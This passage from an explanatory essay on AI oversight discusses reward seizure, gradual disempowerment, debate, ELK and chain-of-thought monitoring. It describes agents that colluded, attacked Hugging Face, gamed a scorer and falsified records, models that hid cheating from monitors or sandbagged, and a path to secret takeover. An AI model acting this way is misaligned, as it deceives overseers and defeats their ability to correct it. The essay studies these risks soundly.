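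Tyre objects that evaluators would give such behaviour a terrible score if it appeared in a simulation. Wentworth answers that the system could reason correctly that its ratings come from the real raters watching, not from the people in the simulation, and so leave the simulated people alone. In the real world, the same reasoning favours locking up the raters. For this to happen, the system only has to understand how its training works; it doesn't have to plan ahead or hide a long-term goal.

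Tyre is only partly persuaded. Early in training, a system has no detailed picture of the rating process, but it can already learn that hurting people is bad, and he suspects that some of this would last. He notes, though, that the system would have to generalise by the right amount. It must get from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to something like "don't violate people's bodies", or it will find a way of hurting people that nobody penalised. But it mustn't generalise as far as "do whatever the raters will score highly".

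Wentworth thinks that more intelligent systems will rely less on fixed habits and more on searching for plans that achieve an aim. Tyre replies that GPT-4 is quite general, and he guesses that it works more like a pile of overlapping habits.

Yudkowsky's claim can be true even if Tyre is right about this. Wentworth points out that Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if a system maximises human ratings, not whether training would produce such a system. The claim therefore supports only one step of the argument that systems will seize the reward.

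### A slower decline

People can lose control even if nobody seizes it. Tyre mentions Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which describes a world where every measure looks excellent but the reality is awful or hollow.

The waterworks example shows how this might happen. The city judges its AI system on cost, complaints and sensor readings. Each year the system proposes changes that improve all three, and the official approves them. Some of the changes are real improvements. Others make complaints harder to file, or move sensors to places where the water is cleaner. After ten years, all three measures are the best they have ever been, but the water is worse and the city depends on the system for information about it.

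The system in this story doesn't resist anyone. The city could still switch it off if people knew they had a reason to and someone else could run the pumps.

In the dialogue, Tyre suggests that ordinary feedback could lead to such a decline. Evaluators reward misleading answers when they fail to notice that the answers are misleading, so accidental misrepresentation can become steadily more sophisticated without anyone intending it.

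Cotra's story has a similar stage, when people can judge the AI, Alex, only by whether profits are rising and life seems to be improving. She expects a coup to follow. In the slower scenario, there may be no coup attempt, so people wouldn't get a warning from a failed one.

### Does reward become the goal?

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained on reward will not necessarily want reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever led to it, but that does not settle what the system ends up caring about, so Turner considers reward tampering relatively improbable.

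He compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child comes to care about doing so, and the other about doing whatever his mother would *evaluate* as hard work and good behaviour. At first they act alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly when they involve him, so he spends more time near the gym teacher and less on his work. If the second child became superintelligent, he would look for an argument or a string of symbols that made his mother give an absurdly high rating. The first child would have no reason to look for one, however clever he became, because fooling his mother isn't a way of working hard.

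Turner's comparison is a stronger objection to some uses of approval than to others, because he is criticizing systems that *aim* at a good evaluation. Christiano's Arthur is designed to do this, while a system trained with RLHF might turn out like either child.

Human behaviour is some evidence that reward needn't become a goal. Neuroscientists know that stimulating certain parts of the brain is intensely rewarding, but they don't spend their lives wired to a stimulator. Evolution is a less comforting example, because it suggests that a training process can instil a lasting goal that differs from the one it selects for. Tyre notes that evolution made people pursue status very persistently, even in careers that didn't exist when the desire evolved.

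One reply to Turner is that training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward, whatever the motive behind it. Cotra takes this position and says that many different motives could lead a model to play the training game. But training can only strengthen behaviour that a system tries, and a system like the first child might never try to fool anyone. That protection seems unreliable in practice. Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate a vulnerable 2% of those users without being asked to look for them.

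Turner's objection may be stronger for some kinds of AI system than for others. One commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* finds Turner's arguments sensible for chatbots that learn by imitation and feedback on single actions, but not convincing for systems that discover a lot of new information and act on it.

### How often do people's aims conflict with approval?

Another objection is based on the 990 answers that the official judged correctly. Evaluators consistently penalise hurting people, cruelty to animals and obvious attempts to escape control, so a system almost never gets more reward by doing these things where an evaluator can see them. The rules against such behaviour are also simple, so a system could learn them early, before it knows much about its evaluators.

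One critic of Cotra's argument thought it at least 40% likely to be right, but would be very surprised if such aims weren't a major part of what the system learned. If they were, a takeover would go against most of the system's motives. The system might also have learned people's preference for benefits that come soon, which would make a long and risky plan less attractive.

The objection offers a different reading of the training scores. Two rules fit all 1,000 answers equally well:

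1. Help people and don't hurt them, and also flatter the official on ten particular subjects.
2. Do whatever scores highest.

A system that learned the first rule would have some bad habits but no reason to attempt a takeover, while one that learned the second might attempt it if it had the chance. We can't tell from the scores which rule a system learned, because the two rules lead to different behavior only in situations that training didn't include.

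Cotra's critics also argue that once a system has reliable ways of doing what people want, training puts little further pressure on it to aim for the score itself, because doing what people want would very rarely conflict with getting a high score. Cotra thinks the two would conflict in almost every complex task, since a model could score slightly higher by being a little less than frank, for example by playing down a small flaw in its work. The pressure would then be continuous, and a general habit of aiming for the score would raise it more often than a set of separate tricks.

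Researchers could test some of this by rewarding a model for one kind of behaviour, then for the opposite, and measuring how much of the first remains. Cotra suggested an experiment like this but doubted that sceptics would accept it as a fair test of her argument.

The objection also barely addresses disempowerment that people approve of. Evaluators can enforce a rule against seizing control only when they recognise that someone is seizing it. The official who approved the new pump software saw it as a saving, so she didn't penalise it.

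### Does approval of single actions remove the motive?

Christiano argues that an approval-directed agent has no built-in motive for takeover. Suppose one action would make Hugh, the overseer, raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates a second action 0.1 higher than the first. Arthur, the agent, takes the second action, because the increase applies to both ratings and doesn't change which is higher.

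In comments on his essay, a reader asked about an action that changes Hugh's ratings more selectively. Suppose that Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh's judgement, and that the ratings would be as follows:

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hack | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that maximised its next reward would hack Hugh, because hacking him earns 1 and leaving him alone earns 0.8. Arthur instead estimates the probability p that the hack will happen, then calculates the expected rating of each action. This is 0.8(1 − p) for doing nothing and 0.1(1 − p) + p for hacking.

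If Arthur thinks the chance of a hack is 10%, doing nothing has an expected approval of 0.72 and hacking has 0.19, so he does nothing. If he thinks the chance is 60%, doing nothing has 0.32 and hacking has 0.64, so he hacks. He switches at about 41%. Either prediction can be self-fulfilling, so Arthur might hack Hugh because he expects to, even though he has no underlying desire to do it. This is the exception to Christiano's claim.

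Christiano accepted that it is hard to know which prediction such an agent would settle on. He relied more on two other protections. Hugh can rate actions that are each too small to contain a whole takeover, and he can rate each action as he would if it never happened. Christiano was more worried that an agent could follow approval in its small internal steps but not in its behaviour as a whole.

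His argument covers only his own design, not systems trained with RLHF. Even for that design, it doesn't rule out people losing power through actions they approve of, since Arthur would propose the pump software if he expected Hugh to like it.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of this debate took place before any model could do the things being debated. More recent evidence comes from systems that try to satisfy their scorers, such as o3, which disabled part of a test's timing. The largest known case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which had been made impossible by mistake.

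OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

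Several findings resemble the training game. The agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. They also believed the scorer would read the records of their work, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying them. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

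The agents were wrong to think the scorer carried out the check they were trying to defeat. They were therefore pursuing their own idea of how someone would judge them, much as Wentworth predicted. But at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

The incident is much weaker evidence about approval. The scorer was software, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason for falsifying records was always to trick that software, not people. The incident also took place in a test, so it shows how trained models behaved but not which part of their training was responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement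 learning runs.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide better evidence of a link with training. They found more gaming after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Wen and colleagues studied approval in particular and found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people. Neither study involved a model trying to gain power.

Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this unless it had already given up on scoring. Some of the volunteers had little chance of scoring well anyway, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". This inclination looks more like a goal nobody chose than a pursuit of reward, although it served a shared effort to beat the scorer.

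In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack feels more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects leading agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company within six months. Those copies could bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. They could gradually gain control of AI development, while governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems.

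Her "halfway" is a personal judgement, not a measurement. The agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and the later steps of her path require goals that last much longer than a test. But she thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on fooling human investigators, so their limited effort to hide is less reassuring.

The investigation had serious limits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the study to one week of a two-month episode. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have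 detected any. METR's chief scientist told reporters that the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

This dependence is more relevant to approved disempowerment than the attack is. People already couldn't judge what the agents had done without help from a similar system, so they would have struggled to find any mistakes the two systems shared.

There were other, smaller incidents. The Indian Express mentions cases at Anthropic and Meta, and METR's president addressed industry-wide patterns in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), a statement to a subcommittee on 30 September. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI told the public that it had slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring. That is some evidence against the assumption that companies will race ahead with only naive precautions, at least after a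 public failure.

Cotra predicted in 2022 that people who disagree about the risk of a takeover could go on citing the same evidence for years. If developers penalise harmful behaviour and no longer see it, they may have fixed the problem or taught the models to hide it better.

### Where the two sides part

Cotra's conclusion depends on the premise that a small but steady advantage for gaming the score will shape how a system acts when it has far more power than it had in training. Turner and the other critics need the premise that a system will adopt the aims evaluators consistently reward, and will keep to them even when breaking them would be to its advantage. Neither premise settles whether approved disempowerment would happen, which depends on whether people can recognise that a plan will take away their control while they are still able to refuse it.

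## Can evaluators be helped to find the harm they miss?

The water official would have rejected Plan A if it had included a page about the old pipes. The simplest way to get that page is to reward the system for writing it. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines Christiano's suggestion to train a system on the evaluator's approval plus a measure of how informative the system's explanation is.

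Suppose the official scores each explanation from 0 to 5, and a developer multiplies that score by a weight before adding it to her approval. Plan B gets a low score because its pumping times depend on patterns in the city's water use that are hard to put into words. Plan C closes the smallest treatment works. It saves little, but anyone can follow the reasoning behind it.

| Answer | Approval | Informativeness | Total with weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 5 |
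|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, leaving out the pipes | 9 | 1 | **10** | 12 | 14 |
| Plan A, explaining the pipes | 1 | 5 | 6 | 16 | **26** |
| Plan B | 7 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Plan C | 5 | 4 | 9 | **17** | 25 |

With a weight of 1, the system scores highest by not mentioning the pipes, because disclosing them lowers approval by 8 points and adds only 4 for information. With a weight of 3, training favours a mediocre plan because it is easy to explain. With a weight of 5, the system scores highest by proposing to poison people and explaining exactly how. Plan B is the best plan, but it doesn't score highest at any weight, because it always scores 2 points less than the version of Plan A that doesn't mention the pipes.

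Saunders proposes two changes. The official scores each plan before she reads its explanation, but remembers everything that earlier explanations taught her. And an explanation earns points only for information that is new to her. With a weight of 1, Plan A and a full account of the pipes now earn 9 + 5 = 14, so disclosure pays. If the system proposes Plan A again, the official gives it a 1 and the explanation earns nothing. Plan C's explanation also earns its points only once. After that, Plan B scores highest. (She must of course read the explanation before anyone carries out the plan.)

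This works only if the official learns something that applies to more than one plan. If she learns only that this chemical is dangerous, the system can propose a similar one. Saunders also points out that training becomes harder, because the system gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once. A system may also learn to exploit a mistake before it learns to explain it, which leaves a period when nobody can detect the problem. Some harmful answers may have no explanation that generalises.

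An explanation can help the official judge how good a plan is, as well as which plan is better, if it includes something she can compare with a fixed standard. For example, she can compare an estimate of the lead level in tap water with the legal limit. But an explanation can give her a lot of new information and still leave her unsure whether the plan is good enough.

### Rare but heavy penalties

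A developer can also punish concealment when someone happens to discover it. In Saunders' *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a system writes critical essays using a library that is too large for the evaluator to search. If the library has 10,000 books and she compares an essay with 100 randomly chosen books, she has a 1% chance of catching an essay copied from one book.

Saunders' rule is to make the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If copying gains the system 1 point and the evaluator detects it 1% of the time, a penalty of P lowers the system's score by 0.01 × P on average, so P must be more than 100 to outweigh the gain. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it must be.

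Now suppose 0.1% of honest essays look copied. With a penalty of 100 points, an honest essay loses 0.1 points on average, a tenth of what copying would gain. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because honesty no longer protects the system completely. If d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and copying gains 1 point, the penalty has to exceed

1 / (d − f)

With d = 1% and f = 0.1%, the penalty needed is about 111 points. With f = 0.5%, it is 200 points, and an honest essay then loses 1 point on average. If false alarms are as common as detections, no penalty works.

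False alarms also change which honest essays the system writes. Saunders imagines a system choosing whether to analyse Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many people have written about Shakespeare that an original essay on him is more likely to resemble an existing one. Suppose the Shakespeare essay is worth 8 points and has a 2% risk of a false alarm, while the blog post essay is worth 7 points and has a 0.1% risk. With a penalty of 100 points, their expected scores are 6 and 6.9, so the system writes about the blog post.

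A system that is uncertain whether its essay breaks the rule also has an incentive to write essays in which a violation would be hard to detect. Saunders would remove this incentive by adjusting the penalty for each answer to the chance of detecting a violation in it. He accepts that this chance is difficult to estimate, but a deliberately low estimate still deters known violations.

Rare penalties are hard to learn from. If a system has a 1% chance of being caught and losing 100 points each time it copies an essay, it has a 37% chance of copying 100 essays without being caught. In that case, training has rewarded copying all 100 times. The score for copying has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so measuring the average to within 0.1 points takes roughly 10,000 attempts. If detection is ten times rarer and the penalty ten times larger, it takes about 100,000 attempts.

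Saunders assumes that the system correctly models the rules. If it does, it could calculate the expected penalty without experiencing it. But reinforcement learning works mainly through the rewards a system actually receives. Developers could add invented examples of copying with the right penalties, though the system might learn to avoid only those kinds of copying.

The water official could send one plan in 100 to a corrosion chemist. That would deter a system that had information about the pipes from proposing harmful plans. A system without that information couldn't tell which plans were harmful, so the penalty might only make it less likely to propose any new chemical. The method also requires someone to define what counts as a violation. That definition sets a minimum standard for answers, much as safety labels do, but doesn't measure how good the acceptable ones are.

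### A critic that gains by finding flaws

The system that wrote Plan A loses approval by mentioning the pipes. A second system would gain by mentioning them if its reward depended on the official rejecting the plan. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a judge decides which is right. If the plan's writer gets a fraction r of the judge's votes, its reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

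A copy of the system is a natural choice of critic because it learned the same things in training. If the system reproduces a painting it memorised, the copy has probably memorised that painting too. But the copy doesn't automatically have access to what the system worked out while producing the answer. If the system hid a message in a picture using a method it devised while making that picture, the copy may be no better than anyone else at finding the message.

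When an argument is too long for the judge to read, the debate can narrow it to a single claim. The writer splits the main claim into ten smaller ones, the critic picks the one it thinks is false, and the writer splits that one into ten more. After six rounds, the judge has to check only one claim out of a possible million. A correct answer holds up whichever claims the critic picks, while a wrong one fails if the critic can trace the error to a claim that is visibly false.

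### When a flaw is easier to hide than to show

The critic may know that something is wrong without being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an "obfuscated argument", in which the writer splits a false claim into parts so that only one part is false and neither side can work out which.

The paper's example is deciding whether a number is prime. Suppose the writer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The writer divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The critic can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. If the critic picks a range at random, it has a one in a million chance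 of exposing the error.

A water plan could have the same structure if its safety depended on a thousand pages of calculations with one subtle mistake. In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives probabilities for the smaller claims, so it can express doubt without locating the mistake.

Other theoretical work, described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), concerns "doubly-efficient" debate, which lets an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with vastly more. But in one sketch of how debate training could produce honest systems, the judge's verdicts must also be trustworthy, and training must try a wide enough range of arguments and settle on good ones. A dishonest debater can make the verdicts less trustworthy by aiming its arguments at the mistakes people predictably make.

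### Does debate help people?

Much feedback on AI systems comes from people who hear only one side. In this arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. In the experiments that *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that human judges who went wrong often did so because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In these experiments the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the adviser chose its own side.

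*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested debate with 507 people. The team wrote 100 pairs of one true and one false statement about ten technologies that few people know well. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the technology in their statements. Each person chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

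Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be chance. Groups whose votes the researchers weighted did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

This is encouraging, but people who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The debate group also started out less accurate than the group with one adviser, which left it more room to improve. There is no good evidence for Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test gave p = 1.0.

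AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall might be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so there were fewer errors to correct. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

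### When does a critic help an AI judge?

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic is useful. A stronger model solved a problem, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version in which the stronger model only defended its own solution. The problems came from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

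| Stronger model and judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

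In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. With only five pairs, the researchers can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability. The result for the larger Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points when they used simpler instructions.

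Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions, the kind of mistake that matters most for hidden harm. A single critique was enough, and adding rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second adviser who defended a solution. This did not help as much, because it gave the judge more advocacy and no independent check.

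Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Both abilities therefore improve as models become more capable, and it isn't obvious which improves faster. Critics also sometimes invented flaws.

### Training a system against its critic

It is easier to help a judge assess a fixed set of answers than to help one during training, when the model can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its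 own solutions.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It wrote comments in the judge's voice, such as claims that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

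With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer wouldn't know when to stop training on tasks where nobody can measure true value.

The critic also caused trouble in early trials by writing longer and longer criticisms, which impressed the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but this also makes a subtle error harder to explain. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found that the answers became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with false objections.

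When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the writer reply to the critic then made up for much of the judge's weakness. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing, perhaps because their judges were more capable or because their debaters weren't being trained.

The most relevant result for hidden harm comes from a side experiment. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers rewarded it only for that, but it learned only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. So a critic can detect a flaw and still fail to convince the judge of it. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a wrong answer is definitely wrong, whereas a critic of Plan A would have to persuade the official about an uncertain future.

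In both debate experiments with AI models, the judge assessed absolute quality, deciding whether one answer was correct rather than which of two was better. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking for a preference. The model learned to exploit the judge's preferences even faster than in ordinary training with a single solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This counts against the hope that comparisons are generally safer than judgements of a single answer. A critic can make a verdict on one answer more reliable by measuring that answer against a fixed standard. But an official who only decides which debater argued better may still choose a bad plan if both plans are bad.

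### Using earlier systems to judge later ones

A critic helps the official with one answer at a time. Amplification aims to make her a better evaluator in general by giving her a team of AI assistants, and to improve the team with each generation:

1. People train a modest system on questions they can judge without help.
2. An evaluator splits a harder judgement into small questions, gives each to a copy of that system, and combines the answers.
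3. Her assisted judgements become the reward for training a more capable system.
4. Copies of the new system become her assistants, and the process repeats.

For Plan A, the official could ask one assistant how the new chemical changes the water, another what the oldest pipes are made of, and a third what the changed water does to pipes of that material. She doesn't have to know chemistry, but she or one of her assistants has to think of asking about the pipes.

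The method works only while the assisted evaluator has the relevant information that the system she is judging has, as informed oversight requires. Suppose the fourth system has learned a pattern from thousands of water companies' records that links certain cost savings to later complaints about lead. If the third system lacks that pattern, a hundred copies of it may not find it, however well the official divides up her questions. Some knowledge of this kind may be impossible to break into small questions.

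Errors can also carry over from one system to the next. If the first system overlooks old pipes, the official will reward the second system for plans that overlook them, and the second system will then help her judge the third. Even if each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound judgement, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 60%.

There is some evidence about how much an earlier system can help. Kenton and colleagues chose their judge to represent a previous generation of AI model. It could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself, and the system it judged soon overtook it. The judge failed quickly when working alone but did much better with the newer system as critic. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight game, including debate. The overseer's success rate fell in every game as the other side grew stronger. Neither study tested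 amplification over several generations.

Amplification could help evaluators considerably in judging absolute quality. It can break a vague question like "How good is this plan?" into specific ones like "How much lead will a litre of tap water contain?", which an assistant can answer with a number. The official still has to decide how much lead to accept in exchange for how much money, but breaking the judgement into parts makes that choice explicit.

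### Asking the system what it knows

If the system already has information about the pipes, developers might be able to extract it directly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem of how to do this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted readings look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The model has information that the cameras are wrong, and the developers want to train a "reporter" that reveals it.

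They can train the reporter only on questions whose answers people know. Suppose the official has 1,000 old water plans whose effects the city has fully investigated. A reporter could get all 1,000 questions right by either of two rules:

- *Direct translation.* Find what the model's internal state implies about the water, and say so.
- *Human simulation.* Work out what the official would believe from the evidence she can see, and say that.

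On the old plans, both rules give the same answers, because the official's beliefs about them are true. The rules differ on Plan A, where direct translation reports lead and human simulation reports clean water. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help because, as *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates, a system that says whatever people are most likely to believe will answer "yes".

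Training the reporter on harder questions requires someone who knows the answers. Better evaluators delay the problem but don't remove it, because a reporter can simulate a well-informed official as easily as a badly informed one. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the central difficulty as learning how an AI's model of the world corresponds to a person's. The AI may represent the water in terms that don't match "lead" or "safe" at all, in which case human simulation may be the simpler rule for the reporter to learn.

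The Alignment Research Center invited proposals for getting the right reporter and published counterexamples to them. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state. A direct translator's answers would depend on the facts, while a human simulator might always report that the water is clean, because the official never sees anything suspicious.

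But a reporter can get around this. If the official would put the chance of lead at 10%, the reporter can use the model's internal numbers as a source of randomness and answer "lead" one time in ten. Its answers then vary with the internal state but still carry no information about the water.

Practical attempts to look inside models have had trouble too. For example, Wen and colleagues' detector mostly failed on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

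Of these remedies, a reporter that reliably translated what the model has learned would help most with judging absolute quality. The official could ask it for the expected lead level, the chance of a disaster and anything else her standards require. The reporter's answers would be only as good as the model's predictions, so it wouldn't help if the model had never learned about the pipes.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

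Developers can already get a cruder view of what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the working notes that many current models write before they answer. These notes sometimes contain what an evaluator is missing, such as the correct answers that models in Tang and colleagues' test withheld to please the user.

A model's reasoning notes are useful partly because the model hasn't been trained to make them please an evaluator. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an experiment in which OpenAI used GPT-4o to read a more advanced model's notes. The advanced model openly planned to cheat on programming tests, in one case by writing code that always returned "true". When the researchers penalised such plans, the model learned to leave them out of its notes and went on cheating. Once the reward depends on the notes, the model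 has a reason to write them for approval, as it does its answers. Developers can therefore use the notes to catch bad behaviour, but if they also use them to train it away, they risk teaching the model to hide it.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that it hid secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

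Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to change how it wrote its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful attacks in simulations involved no written reasoning, only a series of actions.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's detailed safety document for Astra, the system card, as also reporting a decline on the company's standard monitorability tests.

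OpenAI also reports that Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. Astra may well behave better. But the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as much, which could happen if the monitor relies partly on the model's reasoning. Other tests are needed to tell which is true, such as those that examine what a model actually does.

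Greater ability is only part of the reason models' reasoning has become less transparent. An OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, summarised by Inc. Russia, found that design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power also contributed. A smaller model that writes long notes can sometimes match a larger one that writes short notes, and it is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. The study also found that in some tests, models with more control over their notes were no better at evading monitors, so such control is only an indirect sign of danger.

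Developers could therefore choose to keep reasoning readable, though this would involve trade-offs. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design in which a model can process information repeatedly before it writes anything. They worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the design until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

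OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking models that don't depend on the chain of thought. The need is growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Even fully readable notes would leave some harm hidden. A model that copies a memorised painting may not record where the picture came from, and a model that has never connected the new chemical with old pipes can't mention the risk. Reading the notes helps evaluators judge absolute quality only when the notes include the model's own estimate of how an answer will turn out. If Plan A's notes mentioned a risk of lead, the official could lower her score of 9, but she would still need a chemist to tell her by how much.

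## Does it help to judge later, or to judge one step at a time?

If the official scored Plan A after three years of lead tests, she could observe what the new chemical does to old pipes instead of needing a chemist to predict it. But a system rewarded for how things look in three years can also gain by influencing how they look, for example by getting the city to take its water samples where the pipes are new.

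The opposite remedy, judging one step at a time, removes that gain. The official scores each step before it has had any effect, and training gives the step no credit for what happens afterwards.

### Showing evaluators the outcome first

Developers can rarely wait three years to score an answer during training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome instead. A user consults a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates what follows, and the evaluator sees the simulated result before judging the chatbot's advice.

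In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the advice influences her prediction. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by making her too optimistic. A simulator that doesn't read the conversation may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't raise its score by distorting the simulation.

The team tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature and asks the chatbot about three options. The chatbot has a table of every option's features, which the customer can't see. The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit as follows:

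- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,807 for a television when a suitable one costs $1,475 scores 0.82.
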